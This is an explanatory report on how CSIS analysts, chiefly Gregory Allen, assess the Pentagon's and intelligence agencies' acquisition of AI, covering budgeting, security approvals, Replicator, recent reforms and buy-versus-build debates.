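# CSIS analysts on how the Pentagon should acquire AI, and on Replicator

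## Who are the CSIS analysts, and how does the Pentagon buy AI?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is a nonprofit, bipartisan think tank in Washington that has worked on foreign and security policy since 1962. Some of its analysts write about how the US armed forces and intelligence agencies should obtain artificial intelligence, including what to buy from companies, what to build in-house, and how to get finished software to the people who need it. The best known of these analysts is Gregory C. Allen, a former official of the Pentagon's AI office who worked at CSIS from 2022 to 2026. CSIS analysts publish under their own names and do not speak for one another.

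### Who pays for CSIS

CSIS takes money from individuals, foundations, companies and governments. It lists donors by the range their gifts fall in, and it promises on its *Financial Information* page that any publication with its own sponsor will name that sponsor. The top range, $250,000 and up, includes the governments of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and five large arms makers: Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX, General Dynamics and General Atomics. The next range, $100,000 to $249,999, includes Boeing, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles and sells to both carmakers and the military.

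Applied Intuition also sponsored Allen's main paper on the subject, *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer* (2023), according to a note at the end. The paper is about what slows the Pentagon's adoption of AI and autonomous systems, so the company had a commercial interest in the topic.

In *Big Ideas and Big Money*, the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of military influence on US foreign policy, counted $4.1 million from Pentagon contractors to CSIS between 2019 and 2023. Only the Atlantic Council ($10.2 million) and the Center for a New American Security ($6.6 million) received more. These are low estimates because the count uses the bottom of each donation range. It also covers only the 100 largest defense companies and nine others, so it leaves out gifts from a young firm such as Applied Intuition. In a March 2026 update, the top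 three included the Aspen Institute but not CSIS.

The same brief gave CSIS four stars out of five for openness about its donors. It also found that CSIS experts had testified to the House more often than those of any other think tank over two sessions of Congress, which is part of why the funding matters. It adds that naming a donor does not impugn a think tank's independence. The donors also have different interests, since an established contractor like Lockheed Martin and a newcomer like Applied Intuition may be competing for the same budget.

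### The analysts

Allen worked on market analysis and strategy at the space company Blue Origin before entering government. In September 2019 he joined the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's central AI office, and became its director of strategy and policy. He oversaw the department's AI strategy, according to his U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission biography. CSIS announced his arrival in April 2022, and he went on to direct its AI policy unit, now called the Wadhwani AI Center. Much of his writing about the Pentagon therefore concerns problems he once had to deal with, so he has first-hand knowledge of them and also a stake in how people judge those years.

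Aalok Mehta became the center's director in November 2025. He had led responsible-AI policy at Google and run domestic policy at OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT. According to CSIS's announcement, he also worked at the White House, at the Federal Communications Commission and on the House appropriations staff. Allen stayed on as a senior adviser until he announced his departure on *The AI Policy Podcast* on April 16, 2026, and what he has published since leaving is not CSIS work. He is now founder and chief executive of Decision Tree Research, an independent firm that studies the geopolitics of strategic technologies, according to his speaker biography for SEMICON Taiwan, a chip-industry fair.

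Other parts of CSIS cover related subjects. Kateryna Bondar writes on Russian and Ukrainian military AI. Matt Pearl and Lauryn Williams host a podcast on technology and security, and one episode, *The Future of Intelligence*, covers how AI changes intelligence work. The Defense-Industrial Initiatives Group has long studied contractors and the acquisition system. In 2020, Andrew Hunter ran the group and Kathleen Hicks headed the CSIS International Security Program. The two discussed military innovation on a CSIS podcast that BAE Systems, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Thales paid for.

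Both then joined the Biden administration, Hunter as the Air Force's head of acquisition and Hicks as deputy secretary of defense. In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, so CSIS analysts who assessed it were judging a former colleague's project. The ties between CSIS and the Pentagon include CSIS's chief executive since May 2026, Joseph Dunford, a retired general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

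### From a military need to working software

Suppose a military headquarters in the Middle East wants software that picks out vehicles in drone video. Six things have to happen: someone approves the requirement, someone budgets for it, a company signs a contract, a security official allows the software onto the network, the troops receive it, and someone maintains it. In practice, the steps don't always happen in this order, and security approval in particular may be needed more than once. The account below follows Allen's 2023 paper except where it cites another source.

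The requirements process turns a military need into an approved description of what the Pentagon will buy. In the example, the description might state which kinds of vehicle the software must recognize and how quickly. The need often comes from a combatant command, a headquarters that runs operations for a region or function, such as Central Command, which covers the Middle East. For decades, the Joint Staff used the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) to handle needs that involved more than one service. The Pentagon moved to abolish JCIDS in August 2025, but someone still has to write a requirement and get it approved.

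The Pentagon plans and spends its budget through a multi-year process called Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE). An office that wants to pay for the video software in 2029 would normally start making its case around 2027. Congress then appropriates the money in legal categories, called "colors of money", which limit what an office may spend it on. Research and development money can pay engineers to build the vehicle detector. Procurement money buys equipment in quantity, and operations and maintenance money covers running costs. An office that needs a new building for its AI researchers cannot pay for it out of the research budget, because major construction is a separate category.

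In 2020 the Pentagon introduced a more flexible category for software. Congress let 16 programs try it, then rejected the additions the Pentagon proposed for fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

The colors correspond roughly to different organizations. Research agencies and the services' laboratories develop technology, the services' program offices buy it, and combatant commands use it. A combatant command generally has no research money and does not buy equipment at scale, so the headquarters in the example can ask for the software but usually needs a military service to buy it.

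A program of record is a system with its own approved requirement, budget line and responsible office. That status gives it a regular place in later budgets. The Maven Smart System is a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and battlefield information for commanders. Pentagon leaders ordered this year that it become a program of record, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

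The contract settles what the company delivers and who owns the data. Usually the government pays for a product, such as the vehicle detector. Under "data as a service," the company keeps the sensors and the AI, and the government buys only the resulting data. The satellite company Maxar sells imagery this way. Many of the firms that worked with Task Force 59, a Navy unit in the Middle East that began testing unmanned vessels in 2021, also sold data this way. Their drones and algorithms ran on commercial systems and sent data one way into the military network. Because data services count as an operating expense, the task force could pay for them with operations and maintenance money.

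Software needs an Authority to Operate (ATO), a formal security approval, before it can run on a Pentagon network. The team behind the vehicle detector would submit written evidence that it meets the network's security controls, and an authorizing official would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The department has 46 parts, most with only one such official, and some 15,000 networked environments between them. Approval on one network does not automatically apply to another. Allen cites an estimate from the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, that getting an ATO routinely takes 6 to 18 months. Most ATOs expire after three years, and an unplanned change to the software can force the team to start over.

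An AI team may need an ATO before it has built anything. If its training data cannot leave a government network, its programming tools have to run there too, and even TensorFlow, a free and widely used toolkit for building AI models, requires approval. With a continuous ATO, the official approves the way a team tests and releases updates, so the team can release them without applying again each time. Groups that use Platform One, an Air Force software service with such an approval, told Allen that they could release more than ten updates a day. The newest rules cover code that people write with AI's help. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on September 8, 2026.

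Fielding gets the system to its users. Developers and troops often work on different networks, so a vehicle detector that an Air Force office built in the United States may need further approvals before a combatant command can run it. The command also needs suitable computers and people who know how to use the software.

Sustainment is the work that keeps the system useful afterwards. For AI, this includes collecting and labeling new data and retraining the model. A former official told CSIS that a model trained on clear desert scenes performed worse over snow. Sustainment can be a large effort. Colin Carroll, who worked on the Pentagon's first big AI project, put the project's annual budget at $257 million and its labeling staff at 400.

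### The offices in charge

That project was Project Maven, which Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, launched in 2017 to partly automate finding and classifying objects in drone video. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran it through its first year, meant it as a first step toward using AI across the department. In 2018 the Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to take on that wider effort, with Shanahan as its first director.

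In 2022 the JAIC became part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). According to the CDAO's own history, the merger also included the Defense Digital Service, the Chief Data Officer and Advana, a data platform developed in the comptroller's office. The new office was meant to spread data, analytics and AI throughout the department, and its chief reported directly to the deputy secretary.

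That changed on August 14, 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael. Feinberg presented the move as a way to carry out the White House's AI Action Plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some former officials saw a possible demotion, while a defense official said the change would add no layers of review. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, objected that the office had lost its place among the department's top leaders. It argued that putting the office in the research branch would reinforce the idea that military AI was still a research project, when the pressing task was to get it into use.

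Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting principal deputy, gave the office's fullest answer in a 2026 interview with Federal News Network. He acknowledged the worry about "moving AI down" but said the move had made AI more prominent. For instance, he said, the office no longer had to maintain its own business staff and could concentrate on delivering tools. Mapes was defending his own office, but the general idea had some outside support. Mike Brown, a former director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon's innovation offices had multiplied until they became confusing. He welcomed the attempt to organize them under Michael, who now oversees six of them as the department's sole chief technology officer.

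The office is still active. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that gave it seven "pace-setting projects", including Swarm Forge, for new drone capabilities, and GenAI.mil, which offers commercial chatbots to the department's staff. By the CDAO's count, GenAI.mil has had a million users and nearly 40 million prompts. That is about 40 prompts per person, so many of those users have probably done little more than try it. We also can't tell from these figures whether the office would have moved faster or slower under the deputy secretary. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon office in charge of the responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

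On November 13, 2026, the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. In September, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a label that some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. Existing programs, solicitations and partnerships continue under the new name, according to the Pentagon's announcement, relayed by Newsroom America. CSIS's work on the office predates the change and uses the name CDAO.

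Cameron Stanley heads the office, with Mapes as principal deputy. In late November, Vincent found that the office's redesigned website still named only these two officials. An anonymous source told her that the Army colonel in charge of the Maven Smart System had left that post and that several other senior jobs were vacant. Pentagon spokespersons would not say who now runs the program.

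## What, according to Gregory Allen, keeps the Pentagon from adopting AI?

Allen argues that the Pentagon's policies and processes hold AI back more than the state of the technology does. He made this case in *Six Questions*, a May 2023 CSIS paper sponsored by Applied Intuition. He drew on a private roundtable and dozens of interviews with current and former Pentagon staff, allied officials and people in industry, many of whom spoke anonymously. In DefenseScoop's *‘It’s about the DOD’* (2023), he said he pictured his reader as someone on their first day at the JAIC.

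The paper lists six things that an AI project needs: a worthwhile mission, data, computing and network access, skilled people, feedback from users, and a budget. A problem with any one of them can cause the project to fail. Any company that adopts AI would face some of these difficulties, but Allen thinks the worst are specific to the Pentagon.

Allen mainly compares the Pentagon with Ukraine, where two volunteer software engineers worked directly with an army unit on a program that finds camouflaged targets. Soldiers were using it within weeks. Pentagon software routinely takes years, even when it involves no AI. Allen told DefenseScoop that if the Ukrainians can move that fast, much of the difficulty is "about the DOD" rather than AI.

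### Why a better model may not help

Suppose a car factory makes 10 engines and 100 wheels a month. Each car needs one engine and four wheels, so the factory can build 10 cars. If a new AI system triples wheel production to 300, the factory can still build only 10 cars, because engines are the bottleneck, the step that limits total output.

Allen uses this example to warn managers against adding AI where it makes no difference. If enemy missiles are destroying runways and fuel tanks, a deadlier fighter jet may not change the outcome of the battle. By contrast, Maxar has too few people to look at its satellite pictures, and estimates that one analyst would need 85 years to identify every object in a single day's images. Software that picks out the images worth checking helps with that shortage, and the analysts can catch its mistakes.

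The same reasoning applies to adopting AI. A team that trains its model twice as fast gains little if security approval then takes a year.

### Getting and labeling the data

The image classifiers Allen describes learn from pictures that people have labeled. He says they need tens of thousands of labeled images for each type of object, down to a particular model of tank. The pictures also have to vary in angle, lighting and background. In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, and it learned to identify wolves by the snow around them because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow.

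Labeling on this scale takes a large staff. A detector for 20 types of vehicle needs 400,000 labeled images, at 20,000 per type. Project Maven's 400 labelers would each have to label 1,000 images, while a team of ten would have to label 40,000 each. The former official who gave the Maven figures said that no other program in the department came close to matching Maven.

Often the data exists but the AI team can't get it. Another office may own it, a contractor may hold the rights, or it may sit on a network with a different classification. One senior executive told Allen that negotiating over data took more of his time than anything else. In some maintenance units the records are still on paper.

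### Why approving officials prefer to say no

Allen calls the ATO, the security approval for software, a major barrier to AI. He accepts that the department has good reason to check software, since its networks are under constant attack. Part of the problem is incentives. One of his interviewees said that authorizing officials can damage their careers much more easily by wrongly approving software than by wrongly rejecting it. An official who approves software that lets an intruder in may take the blame, while the troops suffer the consequences if the official holds back something useful.

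In *Outpaced*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Katherine Carroll (2026) describes the same incentive. An official who asks for more documents or puts off a decision is legally safe. Many of these officials oversee hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff, so they tend to judge an application by how complete and familiar the paperwork looks. An unusual AI system can therefore be harder to get approved than a conventional one, regardless of which is more secure.

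Slow approval can also make networks less safe. Aaron Weis, then the Navy's chief information officer, complained that a system with a three-year ATO may go without updates for those three years and end up insecure.

Besides data as a service, Allen gives program managers two ways to reduce the problem. They can separate out their unclassified data so that a company can work on it outside government networks, or they can use an environment that already has a continuous ATO, which can let them start work almost immediately. A program that wants its own continuous ATO will probably wait as long as any other program for the first approval.

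### Fixed requirements and divided budgets

AI developers work in rounds, changing the system after users try it and report what went wrong. The Pentagon's requirements process assumed that officials could describe the right product at the start and keep that description unchanged for years. Several of Allen's interviewees said that teams commonly discover a critical requirement long after the contract is signed. Others described contractors who spoke to users briefly and returned months or years later with something that didn't meet their needs. Allen does credit the old joint process, JCIDS, with preventing duplication and helping equipment from different services work together.

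The budget poses a similar problem because it separates money for research, procurement and operations. That suits a tank, which at some point leaves development and enters production, but the same people often develop, run and update software. Officials who tried to combine these jobs told Allen that colleagues thought they were intruding on other offices' responsibilities.

The division also discourages companies. Even when troops love a prototype, setting up a program office to buy it in quantity usually takes years. The head of one large AI company told Allen he had instructed his staff not to pursue Pentagon work, because it never made money.

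### How the waits add up

The example below assumes that the team building the vehicle detector for a headquarters in the Middle East needs new money, has to use government data, and takes six months to build the model. The budget wait is the usual two years or so between making a case for money and receiving it. The approval times are the 6 to 18 months that Allen cites, counted once for the network where the team develops the software and again for the network where the troops use it.

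| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---:|---:|
| Getting money into the budget | 24 months | 24 months |
| Approval on the development network | 6 months | 18 months |
| Building the model (assumed) | 6 months | 6 months |
| Approval on the troops' network | 6 months | 18 months |
| **Total** | **42 months** | **66 months** |

If better tools triple the speed of the engineering, the total falls by only four months. If the team already has money and a development network with a continuous ATO, the total falls to 12 to 24 months. A newly hired engineer may also wait more than a year for a security clearance, although that can overlap with the other waits.

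The sum is only illustrative, because some steps can overlap and the approval times are uncertain. The 6 to 18 months is an estimate for the whole government. Katherine Carroll looked for baseline figures in public and internal government records and found none. People also measure approval time from different dates. A program manager may count from the contract award, while an authorizing official may count from the day a complete application arrives. Carroll concludes from practitioners' accounts that newcomers lose much of their time before the formal review, while they look for an official with the right authority and find out what that official wants. Her work supports Allen's view that approval is a serious obstacle, but it doesn't confirm his numbers.

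### What Allen wants Congress to do

Allen planned a second paper, on remedies. He gave Congress four recommendations in late 2023, in a statement for a Senate forum on AI and national security. Allen, in *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen*, asked for the following changes:

- **Shared infrastructure.** Each program normally provides its own computers, so command centers fill up with one-of-a-kind systems that struggle to exchange data. Congress should pay for common computing and software platforms, along the lines of the Air Force's Platform One.
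- **New programs of record.** The Pentagon should choose a few important uses of AI and create programs for them. He thought the cheap autonomous systems in Replicator were a good candidate.
- **A larger role for combatant commands.** New rules on requirements and colors of money should make it easier for commands to test systems, report problems and share operational data.
- **Career tracks.** Soldiers and civilians should be able to win promotion by acquiring and using AI skills.

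The first proposal would help the vehicle detector most, since it could remove the wait for a development network. The second would take longer to help. Allen says a new program office has to go through the requirements and budget processes he criticizes, though afterward the software would have a more secure place in the budget.

Allen also wanted more money. He told the senators that funding had improved since the JAIC's early days but was still "only a fraction of the overall opportunity". In *Six Questions*, he called Congress's refusal to expand the flexible software budget "penny-wise and pound-foolish", arguing that the existing system wastes more than looser oversight would. He didn't estimate how much either would waste. The appropriators wanted detailed evidence of how the first programs had used their flexibility before they allowed more, a reasonable request given that the argument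 is about efficiency.

The sums have grown since then. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The combined maximum is about three times Maven's reported annual budget, though the Pentagon may spend less.

Even so, commands can run short of the right kind of money. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that commands buy most of their software with operations and maintenance funds, which also pay for training and repairs. The war with Iran has drained those accounts; other CSIS analysts estimate the war's extra cost at $34 billion to $42 billion. In June 2026 the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, with no dedicated line for AI software. Lackey's company,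 Onebrief, sells planning software to combatant commands, so he has an interest in such a line. But the shortage he describes fits Allen's argument that the categories of funding matter as well as the total.

### Does the evidence support him?

Interviews like Allen's are good evidence of how a delay happens but much weaker evidence of which delay matters most. His interviewees are not a random sample, readers can't check the anonymous accounts, and he doesn't say how many people made each complaint.

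The comparison with Ukraine is also imperfect. The two engineers had no ATO to obtain, but they were helping a country fighting for survival, and they were serving one unit rather than a worldwide force. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by a former Army aviation officer, argues that a total war would weaken most barriers to military AI. If so, some of Ukraine's speed came from the war itself, and the Pentagon could not copy that part in peacetime just by cutting paperwork.

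Bureaucracy is only one of the eight kinds of barrier Steckler lists. He starts with the technology, because buying drones quickly is no use if they can't work on their own. Small drones have little room for computers and batteries, and he reports that the best object-detection models perform roughly 30 percent worse on such hardware than in the laboratory. He also blames military culture. The Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones for about a decade and kept the program going until 2025, even though some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed.

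Steckler uses autonomous drones as his case study and says that software-only tools are simpler to build and scale. So Allen's ranking looks right for a program that analyzes video on a server. It is less convincing for a small drone that must navigate and choose targets without a pilot, although Allen's paper also covers autonomous systems.

GAO separately examined 13 AI purchases in depth, four of them at the Pentagon, and interviewed officials at five departments and agencies. All five said that traditional buying was too slow for AI, and all had trouble with data rights and with finding technical experts. This supports much of Allen's list, but it also suggests that many of the problems exist across the federal government. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, said that a contract could take two years to award. Because GAO deliberately looked for problems that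 the agencies shared, its review doesn't show how much worse the Pentagon is. Its 13 cases also aren't a representative sample.

GAO also found that moving too quickly caused problems. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined written requirements, to get new tools as soon as possible. Officials later found that they couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliveries, and they began writing performance measures into new contracts. Allen had asked for flexible requirements rather than none, but Maven shows that the balance is hard to get right. Price can be an obstacle too. The Army rejected one proposal for its planned XM-30 combat vehicle that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year in AI license fees, or more than $500 million a year in all.

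Allen's point about labeled data is the most dated. Companies now sell general-purpose models that can do many tasks without a new training set for each. Steckler cites an official who says that computer vision raised the number of targets Maven could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. Those figures don't measure accuracy. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry 2026) reports that in the latest public test results, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The military still needs labeled examples to find out whether that gap has closed. It also needs access to its own data, and Kane and Chaudhry say that vendor contracts often fail to secure the rights to it.

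Some critics think Allen is asking the wrong question. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, Ayoub (2026) argues that the Pentagon is already adopting new technology at "breakneck speed" but lacks oversight. Allen and Ayoub can both be right, because the Pentagon can buy a chatbot in weeks and still take years to approve a small firm's software. In either case, the speed doesn't show that the product is safe to use.

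### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 have changed

The Pentagon has gone furthest in reforming how it sets requirements and organizes buying. It has abolished JCIDS and replaced its program executive offices with portfolio acquisition executives, who each control a group of related systems. Steckler sees risks in both changes. JCIDS was slow, but companies and buyers learned from it what the military needed. The new executives have more to do, while the department has lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce.

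Dozens of software programs already use a faster acquisition pathway that lets them build in rounds, according to *SWIFT to Launch May 1*, a note by the law firm PilieroMazza, but they still have to wait for an ATO.

The Pentagon has changed the approval rules several times. In May 2025 it set up the Software Fast Track, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Pentagon’s 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms*. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* reports that, after more than 400 responses from industry, the department settled on common security requirements, outside auditors and AI tools for routine checks. That September, the Department of War (2025), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, announced a five-phase system meant to monitor software continuously. Congress then required deadlines for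 ATO decisions, a way to appeal delays, and written reasons for missed deadlines. Katherine Carroll thinks these requirements could begin to correct officials' incentive to say no, if the department enforces them.

There is little sign so far that first approvals have become quick. The software company Second Front commissioned a survey of 200 people involved in ATO decisions, and none reported a wait of under six months. In its sponsored article in Defense One (2026), the company says typical waits still run from 12 to 18 months or longer. Second Front sells a faster route to approval, so it stands to benefit from these findings. The survey also found that 97 percent thought officials could save time by accepting one another's reviews more often, while 44 percent called automatic acceptance largely "aspirational". Katherine Carroll similarly concludes that the reforms mostly help programs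 already inside the system and do little to help people find the right official.

Under the newest rules, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), offices are to use existing or commercial software before they develop their own. The rules don't cover software built with research or prototype money until it moves into acquisition or operational use, so they would do little for the vehicle detector in its early stages. They also treat AI-written code as "unverified input", as Harper reports, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a security- or safety-critical function. That is a sensible precaution, but faster coding could then just leave more work for the reviewers.

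In January 2026 the Pentagon created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive its internal rules on testing, contracting and hiring. Kane and Chaudhry welcome much of what the board has removed, but they argue that a waiver can't supply the engineers, computers or test facilities the department lacks. The department cut the staff of its independent operational test office roughly in half in 2025. In August 2026 it still had not shown the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which were due in July.

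In March, MITRE surveyed 1,235 people who deal with the system for its *State of Warfighting Acquisition Survey* (2026), and more than half still lacked full confidence that the system could continuously deliver what industry develops. Full confidence is a high standard, though, and many of the changes were new at the time.

The divided budget has changed least. The flexible software category is still a limited pilot, according to Lackey. The Barrier Removal Board can do little about that, because Congress sets the colors of money by law and the board can waive only rules that are not in law.

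## Do CSIS analysts want the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to buy AI or build it?

CSIS analysts mostly want the government to buy AI. Allen thinks the Pentagon lags well behind commercial companies in AI. Emily Harding, who directs CSIS's program on intelligence and technology, thinks spy agencies should have to justify building their own software. Allen also wants the government to keep enough experts of its own to question what companies sell it. Buying also carries the risk that the government and a supplier will disagree over how the AI can be used, as happened in 2026 when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over such limits.

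### Buying the data instead of the drone

Allen's best example of buying is Task Force 59, the Navy unit that bought data from companies' drones. If the unit had used its own drone boat to see which boats were moving through a stretch of the Gulf, it would also have had to install detection software on a military network and find people to run the drone boat and the software.

According to Allen's CSIS paper, buying only the data avoided the need for an ATO, because data entering a Pentagon network faces far fewer restrictions than software running on it. Task Force 59 could also pay for the data out of its operating funds and leave the research to the companies. The unit held an exercise every 90 days, so a program that waited six months for an ATO would have missed two. One official told Allen that between exercises the companies changed their hardware every month and their software every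 week. During an exercise, when sailors tried out the equipment, a hardware change took a week and software changes came daily or several times a day.

Because data flowed only one way, from the companies to the military, a company's drone could not easily work directly with military ships and aircraft, which mostly run on classified networks. The method also doesn't suit data that only the government can produce, such as personnel files or recordings from weapons in combat.

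The companies' biggest problem came after the exercises, because by May 2023 the Navy had still not created a program office to buy the systems in quantity. Even a company whose drone had impressed the sailors had to decide whether to expand for orders that might never come. Allen relies on people close to the project and gives no figures for how well the drones performed. His account is good evidence that the companies worked fast, but it doesn't show how much their data helped the fleet.

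### Why many technology companies stay away

The chief executive who told his staff to avoid Pentagon work ran a company with billions of dollars in annual revenue. Besides profit, he worried that chasing military contracts would gradually reshape the company around the Pentagon's procedures. He wanted his staff to excel at AI rather than at "navigating the DOD bureaucratic labyrinth".

In the 2024 CSIS commentary *Why Is the U.S. Defense Industrial Base So Isolated*, Allen and Doug Berenson of the consulting firm Oliver Wyman looked at how far commercial companies have withdrawn from defense work, using data on major weapons programs going back to 1977. Firms with little or no commercial business held 6 percent of these programs by value in 1989 and 61 percent in 2024. The 2024 share rises to 86 percent if we include firms such as Boeing, whose only commercial business is in aerospace.

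Budget cuts after the Cold War started the change. Ford, for example, sold its missile and satellite business in 1990. But shrinking budgets can't be the whole explanation, because companies kept leaving after military budgets recovered. Kodak, which made optical equipment for spy satellites, sold that business in 2004, in a decade when defense spending rose by half after inflation.

Allen and Berenson also blame compliance costs and low profits. A government supplier needs special accounting systems, security systems and staff who understand federal buying. Companies that have already paid for these face little competition from outsiders. Allen and Berenson compare Lockheed Martin's 2023 operating margin of 10.9 percent with Apple's margin of over 44 percent. This overstates the gap, because the Apple figure is its gross margin, before subtracting research and overheads. Apple's operating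 margin was about 30 percent. They acknowledge that defense is a safe business, since the government pays reliably and covers most development costs.

The dataset covers large weapons programs, such as submarines and fighter jets, so it is limited evidence about who sells AI to the Pentagon. Its 2025 agreements with four leading AI companies suggest that commercial firms are more willing to sell software to the Pentagon than the weapons figures imply.

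Allen and Berenson say that to attract more of them, the government might have to accept higher profits, reserve less work for small businesses and give up some control over intellectual property. That control matters a lot for AI, because an agency that owns neither the model nor the data will find it hard to change suppliers.

### Why a buyer still needs its own experts

A government that buys AI still has to judge whether a product works, whether the price is fair and what the contract leaves out. One military program manager told Allen that nearly all the officials who knew enough to ask companies the right questions were leaving for industry.

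Pay is one reason. In 2023 Allen put salaries for people with new doctorates in AI-related computer science at $300,000 to $500,000, more than double what a four-star general or admiral earns. According to a report he cited, fewer than 2,000 people earned computer science doctorates in 2021, and under 0.7 percent of them went into government, which works out to at most 14 people for the whole government. Allen also says that many AI jobs don't require a doctorate.

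He thinks the Pentagon also wastes the experts it has. One office made an AI specialist with a doctorate the direct supervisor of more than 40 people, each of whom needed a performance review every six months, so the specialist had to write more than 80 reviews a year. Another office hired a software developer to build AI, then assigned the developer to oversee contractors because "the government doesn't write code". The Army often gives its data specialists budgeting jobs, partly because those are the jobs that are open.

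Allen picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is. But they suggest that the Pentagon could gain some expertise by letting its current employees do the work it hired them for, without matching commercial salaries. Faster security clearances would also help.

Craig Martell, who headed the CDAO when Allen was writing, described an arrangement in which his office would help the rest of the department prepare labeled data and companies would use it to build the models. The government would need people who understand the data and can test the models, but it wouldn't need to staff a laboratory that competes with Google.

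Hiring is still difficult. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) blames pay caps, a slow hiring process and rules that make recruits sell investments. Mahmood wants Congress to create a part-time reserve of technology workers, which might attract people who wouldn't give up an industry salary altogether.

### What CSIS recommended for the intelligence agencies

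CSIS's Technology and Intelligence Task Force studied how new technology could help intelligence agencies collect, analyze and distribute intelligence. It published its final report, *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge*, in January 2021. Brian Katz, the task force's research director, had covered analysis in *The Analytic Edge*, an October 2020 CSIS brief. Booz Allen Hamilton, Rebellion Defense, Redhorse and TRSS, which all sell to the government, paid for the work.

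Katz expected AI to help an analyst who follows, say, a foreign army by ranking the morning's reports, summarizing them, connecting the people and places they mention, and pointing out evidence against the analyst's current view. He thought AI would be much better at showing what the army was doing than at explaining why.

Katz also described obstacles that most companies don't face. A company can pay gig workers to label its data, but only people with clearances can label secret data. Analysts have to explain how they reached a judgment, which is difficult if part of it came from a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. An adversary might also plant false data to make the model produce errors.

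Even so, Katz thought the analysts themselves might be the greatest barrier. They trust established methods and tend to prefer secret sources to public ones. Managers often change jobs after two or three years, so they have little reason to start a long project that may fail. Katz wanted individual units to be free to acquire the tools that suited them, with data scientists working alongside the analysts to adapt those tools. That is mostly a case for buying AI rather than building it.

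Harding favored buying more strongly in her 2022 report, *Move Over JARVIS, Meet OSCAR*. OSCAR, short for open-source, cloud-based, AI-enabled reporting, is a hypothetical tool that would gather public material, such as social media posts and commercial satellite images, and sort it on unclassified cloud servers. Harding says that culture, security practices and policy have held such a tool back.

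An opinion piece about the report in The Cipher Brief explains what these obstacles look like in practice:

- **Culture.** The agencies exist to uncover secrets, and generations of leaders assumed that policymakers could get public information from newspapers and television.
- **Security.** Agencies have tried to copy public data onto classified networks, which is slow and expensive. Commercial AI tools also need lengthy approval before they can run there. OSCAR would avoid both problems by staying on unclassified servers.
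- **Policy.** Contracts tend to list the tasks a company must perform, when they could describe the result the agency needs and let the company work out how to achieve it.

The report also calls for a rule that any agency wanting to write its own software must prove it would be clearly better than commercial products on performance, cost, efficiency and security. That would discourage agencies from spending years on a poor copy of something they could buy. But the rule is one-sided, because an agency that chose to buy would not have to show that it could later leave the supplier. The cost of leaving may only become clear years afterward. Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing to the intelligence agencies, funded the report.

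### Where the 364 hours came from

Harding writes that a tool like OSCAR could save an analyst as much as 364 hours a year "by some estimates". That is more than 45 working days, or about 17 percent of a full-time year. The figure and much of the wording match an earlier analysis by the consulting firm Deloitte, in which the savings were modeled rather than measured.

Deloitte's team started with the Labor Department's list of what intelligence analysts do. Very few analysts had answered the survey behind that list, so the team added tasks from similar jobs, such as police investigator. It then roughly estimated the effort each task takes and used an algorithm to rate how easily a machine could do it. Tasks that need creativity or personal contact scored as hard to automate. The 364 hours is the upper estimate for an analyst who works with all types of sources.

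So the number is an informed guess about what AI might do, and nobody had timed analysts with and without such a tool. Deloitte itself warns that AI could take up more time than it saves. When hospitals adopted electronic health records, for example, doctors spent longer on documentation, although nurses and clerks saved time. Intelligence analysts may likewise have to spend some of the time they save checking the AI's work.

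### What the agencies use now

The CIA now does some of what Katz described. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that it had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to GovExec (2026). Over the next few years, the agency plans to add AI "coworkers" to its analysts' software to help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards. Humans would stay involved.

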